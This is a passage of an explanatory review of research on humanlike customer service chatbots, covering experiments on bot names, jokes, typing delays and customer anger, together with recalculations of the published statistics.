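# Humanlike Customer Service Chatbots and Customer Satisfaction: The Field Evidence

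## What makes a chatbot humanlike, and how its effect on customers is measured

A customer service chatbot is a computer program that answers customers' questions or handles simple transactions by text or voice conversation. Many companies give the chatbot a name, a face, a few jokes or a pause before each reply, so that using it feels more like dealing with an employee. Researchers in marketing and information systems have tested whether this makes customers happier or more likely to buy, and their results conflict.

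The only difference between a plain chatbot and a humanlike one can be the greeting. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, built a chatbot through which people could sell used clothes to an American retailer. It did the same job for every customer, but some saw the opening "Hello I am an automated service bot", while others saw one like "Hi I'm Teddy", with a first name that the researchers drew at random from the 1990 census.

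The two openings differ in more than the name. The Teddy version is chattier (the clothes are "previously loved" rather than "previously used"), and it doesn't tell customers they have reached a machine. If Teddy's customers behave differently, the name, the tone or the missing disclosure could be the reason. Researchers studying "humanlike design" disagree partly because they changed different features or measured different results under that one label.

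### Humanlike cues

A humanlike cue, which research papers usually call an anthropomorphic feature, is a design feature that makes a chatbot seem more like a person. According to the survey *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), Feine and colleagues listed 42 social cues for conversational software and sorted them by the channel that carries them. For customer service, it is simpler to group cues by the decisions a company has to make about the chatbot's identity, language, timing and voice.

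Identity covers the name and the picture, or avatar. For an experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), researchers called the same chatbot either "bot#156" or "David" and gave it either a picture of a computer or a photograph of a man. The telecommunications chatbot that Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied in *Blame the Bot* (2022) had a cartoon portrait of a young woman and a profile page with her likes and dislikes. That is well beyond normal practice, at least in the Netherlands. In 2021, van Hooijdonk, Martijn and Liebrecht examined the opening screens of 88 service chatbots there for *A Framework and Content Analysis of Social Cues* (2023). Only 39 had a name at the top of the chat window, and 26 of those names were human.

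Humanlike language includes the first person ("I can help"), informal wording, jokes, and signs of emotion such as an emoji or a sympathetic phrase. Schanke and colleagues tested humour by having the chatbot tell one of four approved jokes just before the customer made a price offer.

Typing dots, read receipts and delayed replies are timing cues that imitate a person at a keyboard. Schanke and colleagues point out that a chatbot neither types nor reads, so designers add these cues only to make it seem human. Their delay matched a typing speed of 70 words a minute, so a 35-word reply would take 30 seconds to arrive, which customers may find natural or slow.

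For telephone bots, humanlike cues include a human-sounding voice, interjections, and fillers such as "um". Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that a face or a human-sounding voice is enough on its own to make people react socially to a machine, while the effect of language depends on the wording. If they are right, a text bot with no picture has only the weaker cues.

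Researchers' labels combine cues from different groups. Schanke and colleagues use "social presence" to mean a human name, casual language, typing dots and read marks together, so a result for social presence doesn't show the effect of the name alone.

Researchers check whether people notice the cues by measuring perceived humanlikeness, usually with a questionnaire. Schanke and colleagues asked people to rate the agent on a six-point scale between pairs of words such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". A chatbot can score higher on such scales without seeming more capable. In an experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), the most humanlike version of a chatbot scored 0.39 points higher on "humanlike" than the least humanlike version, but users rated the two about equally on intelligence and competence.

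### Four comparisons

Studies of humanlike chatbots make four different comparisons, and it is easy to cite one as evidence for another.

Some researchers compare versions of one bot that do the same job but have more or fewer humanlike features, as with Teddy and the automated service bot. Crolic and colleagues did this in their online experiments with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant" and "the Automated Customer Service Center". Only this one of the four comparisons directly tests whether humanlike design works, because the design is what changes.

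Other studies compare customers who are told that the agent is a machine with customers who are not. Luo and colleagues ran such a field study and found, as van Hooijdonk and colleagues summarise it, that disclosure at the start of the conversation reduced purchases. That result does not show whether a friendly name helps once customers know they are talking to a machine. A company can combine a human name with disclosure, as in "Hi! I'm Alex, an automated chatbot", a greeting from another experiment that van Hooijdonk and colleagues describe.

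A different kind of study compares chatbots with human employees. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent service conversation. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of the requests and live agents 79% to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for live agents. The survey is good evidence that customers prefer service from people, who solved far more of their problems. It provides very little evidence about avatars, because a chatbot with a more appealing avatar would still have failed to resolve more than half of the requests.

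Finally, some researchers compare customers who treat the bot as a person with customers who do not. The telecommunications company in *Blame the Bot* showed everyone the same chatbot, so Crolic and colleagues could not compare designs in its records. Instead, they counted how often each customer typed the bot's name, assuming that someone who thanks the bot by name is treating it more like a person. But customers who use the name may also be more polite, more patient or having an easier time, and any of those could affect how they rate the service.

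### What a firm can gain or lose

The studies use four main outcomes. A satisfaction rating is the score, usually one to five stars, that a customer may leave after the conversation. Company evaluation is the customer's opinion of the firm as a whole, which Crolic and colleagues measured on seven-point scales such as "unfavorable" to "favorable" and "unprofessional" to "professional". Purchase intention is whether customers say they will buy in the future. In the same experiments, participants rated how much they agreed that they would buy a camera from the company, or would look for another seller. Conversion is the share of customers who complete the transaction the firm wants. For the clothing retailer, that meant accepting the offer, giving an address and obtaining a shipping label.

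Conversion is the only measure that records what people did, but it can be used only when there is a transaction to complete. A customer disputing a phone bill has none, so researchers who study complaints have to rely on ratings and questionnaires, while those who study sales can count sales. The two groups of researchers are therefore often studying customers in quite different moods.

A firm can do better on one measure and worse on another, because the measures capture different customers at different moments. If a joke keeps a few hesitant sellers in the conversation until they accept an offer but mildly irritates everyone who would have accepted anyway, conversion rises and the average rating falls. Schanke and colleagues similarly suggest that a customer might trust a humanlike agent more but find it inefficient and go elsewhere. There can also be a drawback within a single measure.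 Their most humanlike bot made customers more sensitive to how much money the retailer offered.

### Random assignment and regression coefficients

Experiments are needed even though most companies already hold thousands of chat records, because nobody controlled which customers in those records got which treatment. If angry customers who use the bot's name leave lower ratings than angry customers who don't, treating the bot as a person might be the cause. But a conversation that goes badly could also make customers angrier, lead them to type the name in exasperation, and result in low ratings, even if using the name had no effect. Crolic and colleagues adjusted for how well the software recognised each customer's messages and for the length of the conversation, but these adjustments can account only for what the company recorded. They also acknowledge that some of the anger arose during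 the chat.

Random assignment gets around this. If chance decides which customers meet Teddy, the two groups will have roughly equal proportions of angry people, patient people and people who dislike chatbots, and will be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. A gap between the groups that is too large to be luck must then come from the bot. A field experiment does this with real customers in a working business. Crolic and colleagues also ran online experiments, in which they paid participants to read a story about a camera purchase and then use a simulated chatbot. Random assignment makes the cause clear in those experiments too, but unlike customers in a field experiment, the participants had no camera or money at stake.

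Researchers usually report the result as a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several things at once. Leaving out the interactions, the one that Schanke and colleagues used for conversion looks like this:

Conversion = *a* + *b*₁ (one cue) + *b*₂ (two cues) + *b*₃ (three cues) + *c* (cash offer) + error

Each cue variable equals 1 if the customer got that number of cues and 0 otherwise. The constant *a* is the conversion rate among customers who got no cues and an average offer, and each *b* is the percentage-point difference between that rate and the rate for customers who got one, two or three cues. In the retailer's case, *a* is 0.026 and *b*₃ is 0.108, so 2.6% of customers completed the transaction with the plain bot and about 13.4% with all three cues. Schanke and colleagues call this a "10.8% increase", which readers could easily misread as a rise from 2.6% to 2.9%.

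Each coefficient comes with a standard error, which shows how much the estimate might vary by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 2 suggests a true value between about 1 and 9 points. Some equations also include the product of two variables, such as use of the bot's name and anger. The coefficient on that product, called an interaction, shows whether the effect of one variable depends on the other. Not all coefficients are in percentage points. Crolic and colleagues modelled star ratings with an ordered probit, a method for ranked categories, in which a coefficient's sign shows the direction of an effect but its size does not translate directly into stars.

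### Two theories

One of the two ideas behind this research is that people apply social habits to machines that give social signals. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, described experiments in which people judged computers by rules they would use for each other, such as trusting praise of others more than self-praise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people do this without thinking. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts, they return a computer's politeness and favour a computer on their own team, even while they deny that a computer deserves such treatment. A chatbot's name and small talk are meant to make customers more trusting and more willing to share personal details such as a home address. It is uncertain how far the habit still holds. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop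 computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers socially, which suggests that the effect is limited to technology that is still new. Chatbots may count as new, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the effect to apply to them.

The other idea comes from consumer research. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on what customers expected and how far the experience departed from it, and tested the model on people's views of a flu vaccination. The departure is performance minus expectation. If a bot's service is worth 4 on a seven-point scale, it meets the expectations of a customer who expected 4 but falls two points short for one who expected 6. Researchers call that shortfall an expectancy violation. So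 anything that raises expectations without raising performance, as a human name might, can lower satisfaction. A known weakness of the theory, described in TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, is that people who expect bad service and get it have their expectations met but are not satisfied. Some researchers therefore compare performance with what customers want or with their past experience. This matters for chatbots because many customers expect very little from them.

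Both theories could be true of the same customer. Someone might warm to Teddy during the conversation, complete the purchase, and still feel let down afterwards.

### Scripted bots and language-model agents

Much of the field evidence comes from scripted bots, which recognise a request and return a prewritten answer. Schanke and colleagues built theirs on Google's DialogFlow and added rules such as "if the customer says this, do that". The humanlike cues in such a bot are lines and settings chosen by a designer, so they are easy to add or remove in an experiment. Newer customer service bots are often language-model agents, which use a large language model to compose replies and may also carry out tasks such as changing an order.

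Language models change the research question. They write fluent, often friendly prose without designers adding touches such as jokes, so even the "plain" version of a bot built on one may seem fairly human, and its tone can vary between conversations. Such a bot can also handle unscripted requests, which may narrow the gap between what its humanlike manner leads customers to expect and what it can do. Older studies may therefore overstate the harm from disappointed expectations. They may also overstate the benefit of a name and typing dots, if customers now meet conversational bots everywhere.

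Researchers and companies hold three broad positions on humanlike cues in chatbots. The first is that the cues help, because customers who feel they are dealing with someone are more willing to complete a transaction. The second is that they backfire with angry customers, who expect more from a humanlike bot and punish the company when it falls short. The third is that presentation matters much less than whether the bot solves the customer's problem.

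## The case that humanlike cues increase sales

Humanlike cues may increase sales by earning customers' trust, which makes them more willing to share the personal details a transaction needs. A shop can't post a parcel without an address, and a customer who feels uneasy with the chatbot may leave when asked for one. Schanke and colleagues draw on research into computer interfaces, where designers used greetings and small talk to win people's trust and get them to say more about themselves.

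The clothing retailer they studied is a good place to test this because its customers have to trust it. They give it their home address to get a shipping label, then post their clothes before it makes its final evaluation and pays.

### The used-clothing experiment

Before the experiment, customers sold clothes to the retailer through a web form or by writing to employees over email and Facebook Messenger. Schanke, Burtch and Ray put a bot on the retailer's Messenger page to do what the employees had done, and 323 customers used it in late 2018.

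The researchers randomised three cues separately: social presence (a human name, casual language and typing signs), a delay before each reply, and a joke the bot told while it worked out the estimate. Each cue was either on or off, which made eight versions of the bot. They also randomised the cash offer, around $3.50 an item, to see whether the cues changed how customers reacted to the price.

Conversion was lowest with no cues and highest with all three. The customer and sales numbers below are estimates that assume the eight versions were equally common.

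| Cues | Customers | Conversion | Gain over no cues | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 40 | 2.6% | – | 1 |
| One | about 121 | 9.3% | 6.7 points | 11 |
| Two | about 121 | 7.6% | 5.0 points | 9 |
| Three | about 40 | 13.4% | 10.8 points | 5 or 6 |

Customers who encountered at least one humanlike cue completed the sale more often than those who encountered none. But customers who encountered two cues completed it slightly less often than those who encountered one, so it isn't clear that each extra cue adds anything.

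In a repeat with 546 people, humanlike cues raised conversion by about 5 points (p = 0.046). If the cues had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large a little under 5% of the time, which just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The true gain could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points.

Schanke and colleagues also broke down the results by how far customers had gone in disclosing personal details. Customers of the humanlike bots seemed more willing to disclose what the transaction needed, as the trust argument predicts. But Schanke and colleagues call this evidence descriptive, and they think this willingness accounts for the gain "at least in part". They are right to be cautious, because customers were randomly assigned to a bot, but those who stayed long enough to reach the address question were not a random group. If the joke persuaded some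 hesitant people to stay, the people who reached that question with a humanlike bot were a different mix from those who reached it with the plain one.

### How customers react to the offer

With all three cues, customers were also more sensitive to the cash offer. The researchers estimated the effect like this:

Effect of three cues on conversion = 0.109 + 0.211 × (offer − usual offer, in dollars)

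At the usual offer, the bracket is zero and three cues add 10.9 points (10.8 in the equation without interactions). The effect rises to about 16 points (0.109 + 0.053) if the retailer offers 25 cents more and falls to about 6 points (0.109 − 0.053) if it offers 25 cents less. The gain disappears when the offer is about 52 cents below the usual one (0.109 ÷ 0.211), or about $2.98 when the usual offer is $3.50. Below that, the equation predicts that the cues reduce sales.

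A retailer should treat the $2.98 threshold as a rough estimate. The 0.211 estimate has a standard error of 0.087, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.39. Even if the 0.109 estimate were exactly right, the break-even point could be from 28 cents to almost $3 below the usual offer.

Schanke and colleagues attribute the result to how people think about who is making an offer. Customers see a computer's price as the output of a formula, but a person's price might be inconsistent or an attempt to take advantage of them, so they ask whether it is fair and whether they could get more. Schanke, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, describes a customer's view of a machinelike bot in the university's article *How AI-powered chatbots can make – or break – consumer trust*: "I'm not thinking about any sort of intent behind the offer."

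That is plausible, but the plain-bot data give it very little support. *Effects of 'Humanizing' Chatbots* (Schanke, 2020), the supplement to the published article, reports the full equation. For the plain bot, predicted conversion is 1.7% at the usual offer and falls by 5.8 percentage points for each extra dollar. Taken literally, this means people were less willing to sell their clothes when the retailer offered more for them. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the slope could easily be zero. The negative estimate probably only reflects a low offer to the one or so customers who sold through the plain bot.

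Hardly anyone sold to the plain bot at any price, so the experiment can't show that people accept low offers from a machine. The difference in price sensitivity could also have arisen because most of the plain bot's customers left for reasons unrelated to money, so the offer made little difference to them. Any feature that kept people in the conversation would then make price appear to matter more, even if customers weren't thinking about fairness.

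### How much rests on 27 sales

The supplement repeats the preprint's 0.109 and 0.211, so the main numbers are the same in the published version. The abstract changed in one respect, replacing the preprint's "offer elasticity" with "offer sensitivity". The new term is more accurate because an elasticity compares percentage changes, while 0.211 is a change in conversion per dollar.

One of the supplement's checks is less reassuring. A straight-line equation can predict impossible results, such as a conversion rate below zero, so Schanke dropped five customers with impossible predictions and reran it. Three cues still added 11.7 points at the usual offer. The extra price sensitivity was 0.0295, only 1.3 times its standard error of 0.0230. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about two, yet the table marks the estimate as significant. The entry for two cues is also 0.0295, so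 one of them may be a copying mistake. Logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, did find a clear difference in price sensitivity, but it relies on the same handful of sales.

All the comparisons depend on the plain bot's 2.6% conversion rate, which probably reflects one sale among 39 customers. If two more of those customers had printed a label, the rate would have been 7.7%. The gain from one cue would have shrunk from 6.7 points to 1.6, the gain from two cues would have vanished, and the gain from three would have halved.

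The plain bot's single sale could be due to chance. If the cues did nothing and the 27 sales fell at random among the 323 customers, a group of 39 would have one sale or none about 13% of the time. The regression makes the result look more certain, but its standard errors are unreliable when one group has only one sale. The repeat is therefore better evidence than the original experiment, and its estimate of 5 points is a better guide than 10.8 to what a shop might gain.

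### The joke and the name

Counting cues also hides which of them worked. An equation with a separate term for every cue and every combination was too much for so few sales, and it wasn't statistically significant overall. Schanke then estimated a simpler one, with a single average effect for each cue:

| Cue | Change in conversion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | +6.7 points | 3.2 |
| Social presence | +1.8 points | 3.1 |
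| Delay | −1.2 points | 3.0 |

Only the joke had an effect distinguishable from zero. This is a problem for the argument about trust, because customers can enjoy a joke even when they know the agent is a machine. This joke also gave people something to do while they waited for a price. The name and casual language, which are much closer to what companies usually mean by a humanlike chatbot, made little measurable difference. Schanke warns that these results are far from conclusive, and with 27 sales the experiment could have missed a benefit of several points from the name.

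The simpler equation also links the price sensitivity mainly to the delay. Customers who experienced the delay were 15.6 points per dollar more responsive to the offer (standard error 5.4). The pause may have suggested that a person was working out the price, which would fit the fairness explanation, or it may just have given customers time to consider whether the price was good.

The researchers also tested the cues on 426 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person used the plain bot or a version with one cue, then rated it on a scale from −100 to 100. They rated the joking bot higher than the plain one and the delayed bot lower. Schanke points out that a slower bot also lowered these workers' hourly wage. Shoppers don't have that reason to dislike a delay, though they may be just as impatient.

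People found a bot with a name like "Customer Service Chatbot" more likeable than one with a human name, according to UWM. Schanke suggests that people realized they were talking to a machine anyway and may have felt deceived. In the field experiment, the plain version, which sold less, announced that it was a bot, so it may have had the more likeable greeting.

These results would be consistent if the joke produced most of the sales. In that case, a company could keep the joke, tell customers they are talking to a machine, and lose few sales. No version of the clothing bot separated the name from the disclosure, so the experiment can't show whether this would work.

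### Whether trust closes the sale

Few experiments measure the trust step directly. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports one that does. Researchers assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of a chatbot that were humanlike to different degrees, and told them all it was a language model. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally, varied its reply speed and asked friendly follow-up questions.

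After the conversation, each participant played a trust game, a standard economics exercise in which a player hands over points that the other side may or may not repay. Participants chose how many of 100 points, which had real value, to give the chatbot. They gave the most and least humanlike versions almost exactly the same amount. A study can miss a real difference because it is too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual conventions.

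But the humanlike version did get people to send more messages, which suggests another way cues could raise sales. Customers who enjoy the conversation may stay in it longer, and some who would have left may finish the transaction. This would also explain why a joke worked on the clothing retailer's customers.

The trust game is an imperfect test of the sales argument. Participants had talked about everyday subjects such as food, nobody asked for their address, and people who give points to a chatbot may not trust it with their clothes. Average results can also hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with a human name and informal style but no added warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country, those differences are only suggestive.

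In some situations, people may share less with a bot that feels like a person. A marketing scholar writing in Fast Company (2025) describes research on embarrassing purchases, where humanlike chatbots can backfire. These customers may be glad that nobody is there. An address is personal but not embarrassing, so the clothing experiment can't show how people behave when the information makes them uncomfortable.

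Schanke has since worked on another Messenger experiment, in which humanlike cues did harm. George Mason University's *Nonprofits are in trouble. Could more sensitive chatbots be the answer?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in hundreds of real conversations at a women's health organisation in Minneapolis. The humanlike version of the bot used typing bubbles and slightly delayed replies. The researchers also varied how emotional its appeals were, from facts and statistics to words such as "unjust". Moderately emotional appeals kept the most people to the end of the conversation, where a contact and donation form appeared. Typing bubbles and delays lowered the share who got that far. One of the researchers, Siddharth Bhattacharya, suspects that human cues from a bot feel creepy when the subject depends on empathy.

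That experiment measured completed conversations, not how much people donated. Still, it used the same channel and much the same timing cues as the clothing experiment, and there is no sign in either that the timing cues helped. A shop that copies the typing dots but not the joke may be leaving out the part that works.

### First names at Southwest Airlines

A much larger set of real conversations comes from Southwest Airlines, though the agents there were people. On 16 March 2018, the airline began requiring its customer service agents on Twitter to sign replies with their first names instead of a two-letter code. Gao, Rui and Sun treated the change as a natural experiment in *The Value of Humanization in Customer Service*, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing abruptly. Customers had no warning, so they couldn't have timed their complaints around the change.

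The researchers used 8,214 conversations from the month before and the month after. They measured engagement (whether the customer replied to the agent's first response) and resolution (whether the conversation ended with the problem settled). They also used software to detect profanity, in case customers became ruder once they knew a person was reading.

To separate the effect of the names from everything else that might have changed that spring, they tried several methods. The simplest compares conversations before and after the date, adjusting for things like the customer's subject and the agent's speed and politeness. Another finds similar conversations from before and after, at Southwest and at other airlines, and compares the changes. A third uses American, Delta and United to construct an artificial airline that behaved like Southwest before the date, and then compares Southwest with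 it afterwards. The estimated gains vary enormously:

| Method | Engagement | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, one month each side | 8.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Before and after, one week each side | 22.6 points | 28.1 points |
| Matched conversations | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| Artificial comparison airline | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |

Every estimate is positive, which is good reason to believe that the names helped, but the size of the effect is less certain. The matched comparison implies that the share of customers who replied rose from 40% to 45.4%, while the artificial airline implies a gain less than half that size. Customers did not become measurably more abusive.

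Gao and colleagues also checked whether their method would find an effect where there shouldn't be one. They tried the same date in 2017, the three other airlines, and two earlier dates in March 2018, and found nothing significant. The check for 8 March 2018 was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, with an estimate of 20.6 points for engagement and a standard error of 19.8. The checks on the other airlines were much more precise, and they make an industry-wide change an unlikely explanation.

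Neither replies nor resolutions directly measure customer satisfaction or sales. A reply on Twitter could be a thank-you or a new complaint, and the researchers could judge resolution only in the 3,258 conversations where the customer replied. If names drew replies from more cooperative customers, some of the improvement in resolution came from a change in who replied.

The bigger problem for chatbot designers is that a first name reassured Southwest's customers that they had reached a person, which was true. The published version of the study, Gao, Rui and Sun (2023), *The power of identity cues in text-based customer service*, added a randomised experiment to find out why the names worked. The effect came mainly from people who were unsure or suspicious about whether the agent was human, and it worked by increasing trust and perceived empathy. A bot called Teddy can give the same reassurance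 only by misleading people. Gao told Gies College of Business' *The Power of Identity Cues in Text-Based Customer Service* (2023) that "customers still want to talk to human beings."

Names can also change how agents behave. Temple University's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* reports field experiments in which employees responded faster and more effectively when they knew customers could see who they were. A name won't have this effect on a bot, which has no reputation to protect. Gao and colleagues adjusted for reply speed, length and politeness, which should remove some of this effect at Southwest, but agents can try harder in ways those measures miss.

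Evidence from T-Mobile, which gave its social media agents personal profiles, has the same limit. Tulane University's *New study shows how personal profiles transform social media customer service* (2025) reports that, in a randomised online experiment, people who saw a personal profile were more satisfied than those who saw a standard one, partly because the agent seemed warmer and more competent. A designer can probably make a bot seem warmer, but making it seem more competent looks harder, since the humanlike cues in the six-country experiment didn't do so.

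## The case that humanlike bots lower satisfaction among angry customers

Customers with a wrong phone bill are more likely to be angry when the chat opens than customers selling old clothes to a retailer, and they may react quite differently to a bot with a friendly name and a cartoon face. Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 20% of call centre conversations involve hostile or complaining customers. They argue that a humanlike bot makes these customers less satisfied, lowers their opinion of the company and makes them less likely to intend to buy from it, but doesn't have these effects on other customers.

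### Why anger might matter

When a bot has a face and a name, people credit it with agency, the ability to plan and act. They expect it to notice that they are upset, work out what to do and do it. They are also more willing to hold it responsible if it fails, as they would an employee.

A human name and face don't make a bot any better at its job, so any increase they cause in customers' expectations leads to more disappointment. This argument applies Oliver's account of satisfaction to chatbots.

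Disappointment alone doesn't explain why angry customers react differently from calm ones, because both expected more from the bot. Crolic and colleagues explain the difference with psychological research on anger. Anger pushes people to act quickly against an obstacle and to look for somebody to blame, even somebody who didn't cause the anger. A calm customer may notice that the bot was less useful than it looked and move on, while an angry one leaves a low rating or buys elsewhere next time.

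If this explanation is right, a humanlike bot should raise expectations among all customers, including calm ones. The drop in satisfaction among angry customers should disappear if the bot solves the problem, because it has then met their expectations. It should also disappear if the company lowers expectations in advance.

The researchers distinguish anger, which people feel when they blame another person, from frustration, which they feel when they blame the situation. The two are hard to tell apart after an hour on hold, and when the researchers checked that a story made people angry, they combined answers about anger and frustration into one score.

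### The phone company's chat records

The telecommunications company gave the researchers 461,689 chat sessions from one European country, covering September 2016 to August 2017. Most were short, and the average session had 3.6 customer messages. Customers rated 34,639 of the sessions (7.5%), and the average rating was low, at 2.16 out of 5.

The researchers took use of the bot's name as a sign that a customer was treating it as a person, but customers typed the name only about 3 times per 100 sessions. To measure anger, the researchers used LIWC, a program that compares text with a dictionary of words sorted into categories. Its scores are the percentage of words in each category, as *Details of LIWC Analysis* explains for legislators' tweets. A ten-word message with one angry word scores 10 for anger, and the session's score is the average over all the customer's messages.

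The equation for the star rating was:

Satisfaction = *b*₁ (name uses) + *b*₂ (anger) + *b*₃ (name uses × anger) + *b*₄ (recognition rate) + *b*₅ (recognition variance) + *b*₆ (number of messages) + error

The recognition rate is the software's confidence, as a percentage, that it understood what the customer typed. Recognition variance measures how much that confidence varied during the chat. Crolic and colleagues estimated their equation together with a second one that adjusts for the fact that only some customers leave a rating.

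An ordered probit treats satisfaction as a hidden quantity, and the rating is one star higher for each threshold that quantity passes. The coefficients are in standard deviations of the part of satisfaction that the equation doesn't explain. Dividing each published coefficient by its z-value gives the standard errors below.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Name uses | −0.055 | 0.055 |
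| Anger | −0.002 | 0.02 |
| Name uses × anger | −0.167 | 0.085 |
| Recognition rate (per percentage point) | +0.013 | 0.001 |

Neither using the name nor being angry had a detectable effect on its own. The combination did, though only just (p = 0.05). Using the name once changed a customer's satisfaction by this much:

Effect of one name use = −0.055 − 0.167 × anger

The effect is −0.055 for a customer who used no angry words, which could easily be zero. It is −0.350 for a customer with an anger score of 1.77, one standard deviation above the average. The equation predicts about the same change if the recognition rate falls by 28 percentage points, so the effect would be large for these customers.

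### An error in the published effects

Crolic and colleagues also report an effect of −0.329 for customers one standard deviation below the average anger score, almost as negative as the effect for the angriest customers. They suggest that the "mere presence of anger" may be enough to make treating the bot as a person harmful.

The figures in the paper's table give a different number. Average anger is 0.064 with a standard deviation of 1.706, so one standard deviation below the average is −1.642. Putting that into the equation gives −0.055 + 0.274, or about +0.22. The coefficients therefore imply that these customers would be *more* satisfied when they used the name.

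| Anger score | Effect in the paper | Effect calculated from the paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 (one standard deviation above average) | −0.350 | −0.350 |
| 0 (no angry words) | +0.011 | −0.055 |
| −1.64 (one standard deviation below average) | −0.329 | +0.22 |

The published −0.329 is what the equation gives at an anger score of 1.64, so somebody probably dropped a minus sign. The corrected figure, for a score of −1.64, doesn't describe any customer, because an anger score is a percentage of words and can't be negative. The claim about the mere presence of anger therefore loses its support. The mismatch at zero anger matters less, because both figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

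The result for angrier customers survives the recalculation, but it describes a small and extreme group. The average anger score was 0.064, with a standard deviation 27 times as large, so almost everybody scored at or near zero and a few people scored very high. At most 3.6% of sessions can have reached 1.77 (0.064 ÷ 1.77), since otherwise the average would be higher. That is far below the 20% of call centre conversations in the estimate that Crolic and colleagues quote. The published averages and correlations imply that no more than a few hundred of the 34,639 rated sessions included both the bot's name and that much anger.

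### What typing the name might mean

The anger score probably captures only a small part of the anger in these chats, because a dictionary misses customers who are furious in polite words. In Crolic and colleagues' later experiments, angry people were much less satisfied than calm ones. In the chat records, however, the anger score made no difference to satisfaction unless the customer also typed the name, and its simple correlation with the star rating was slightly positive (0.06). The researchers tried a more modern language-processing method but had no chats already labelled as angry or not to train it on.

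Typing the bot's name is also ambiguous, because customers may do it in thanks or in exasperation. If people add the name when they feel strongly either way, its use will go with high ratings in happy conversations and low ratings in angry ones, whatever they think the bot is. Another of the researchers' checks fits this reading, since using the name went with higher satisfaction among customers whose words were positive (interaction of 0.051, p = 0.001). Crolic and colleagues take this as a sign that humanlike bots please happy customers, which is also possible.

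Because some of the anger arose during the chat, they also estimated a version of the model that treated anger as an outcome and sorted customers into angry and not angry. Using the name lowered satisfaction by 0.573 among angry customers (p = 0.04) and made no clear difference among the rest. This is some reassurance that the pattern doesn't depend on one equation. But in the same model, customers who used the name were more likely to be angry (0.289, p < 0.001), which is what would happen if people started typing the name in exasperation as the chat went wrong.

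The most obvious missing variable is whether the bot solved the problem. The recognition rate is a poor proxy for this, because a bot can recognize every word of a request to cancel a contract and still be unable to cancel it. Unsolved problems could therefore explain the whole pattern, even if customers expected nothing special from a humanlike bot.

Some of the researchers' accounts for managers make this evidence sound stronger than it is. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, write that the chatbot's humanlike appearance had a negative effect on angry customers in the field study, although every customer saw the same appearance. Hadi (2019), one of the four researchers, reported in an early account, *When Humanizing Customer Service Chatbots Might Backfire*, that humanising the bot improved satisfaction except among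 angry customers, but the published analysis found no such general improvement. The records can suggest that anger matters, but only the experiments can support the causal claim.

### Four experiments with a camera

Crolic and colleagues recruited participants for their online experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some used a plain chatbot called the "Automated Customer Service Center", while others used Jamie, which had a portrait and wrote in the first person.

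The researchers chose a gender-neutral name and face because the phone company's bot was a smiling young woman, and customers direct more anger at female employees than at male ones. Customers may not treat bots the same way. In a laboratory study and a field study with 826 participants in all, *Untouchable them* found that angry customers were more satisfied with female chatbots than with male ones after a service failure.

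In the first experiment's story, the participant's new camera arrives broken and the replacement won't come before a trip. The angry version adds a late delivery, a long time spent working out the fault, and a phone call in which the company puts the participant on hold and passes them between employees. The bot explains how to return the camera and then promises that an employee will be in touch, so it only partly solves the problem.

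The table shows the averages from all four experiments and from a separate one on sadness. Satisfaction is rated from one to five stars, and the other two measures run from one to seven.

| Situation | Measure | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry customers, broken camera | Satisfaction | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Calm customers, broken camera | Satisfaction | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad customers (separate experiment) | Satisfaction | 1.90 | 2.53 |
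| Angry customers, question not settled | Company evaluation | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry customers, question not settled | Purchase intention | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Angry customers, no warning about the bot | Company evaluation | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Angry customers, warning about the bot | Company evaluation | 4.25 | 4.32 |

In the broken-camera experiment, with 197 usable participants, angry people gave the humanlike bot about half a star less than the plain one (p = 0.04). Calm people gave it about a quarter of a star more, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

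Whether a company should humanise its bot depends heavily on the uncertain quarter-star gain among calm customers. If 20% of customers are angry and both differences are real, a humanlike bot raises the average rating by about 0.13 stars (80% of 0.28, minus 20% of 0.49). It would raise the average until about 36% of customers were angry. If calm customers are really indifferent, the same company's average falls by about 0.1 stars. Crolic and colleagues advise companies to detect anger early and send angry customers to a plain bot, or to use plain bots wherever people mostly complain. The advice about complaint lines is safer because it doesn't require software to recognise anger, which seems difficult judging by the chat records.

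#### Sadness

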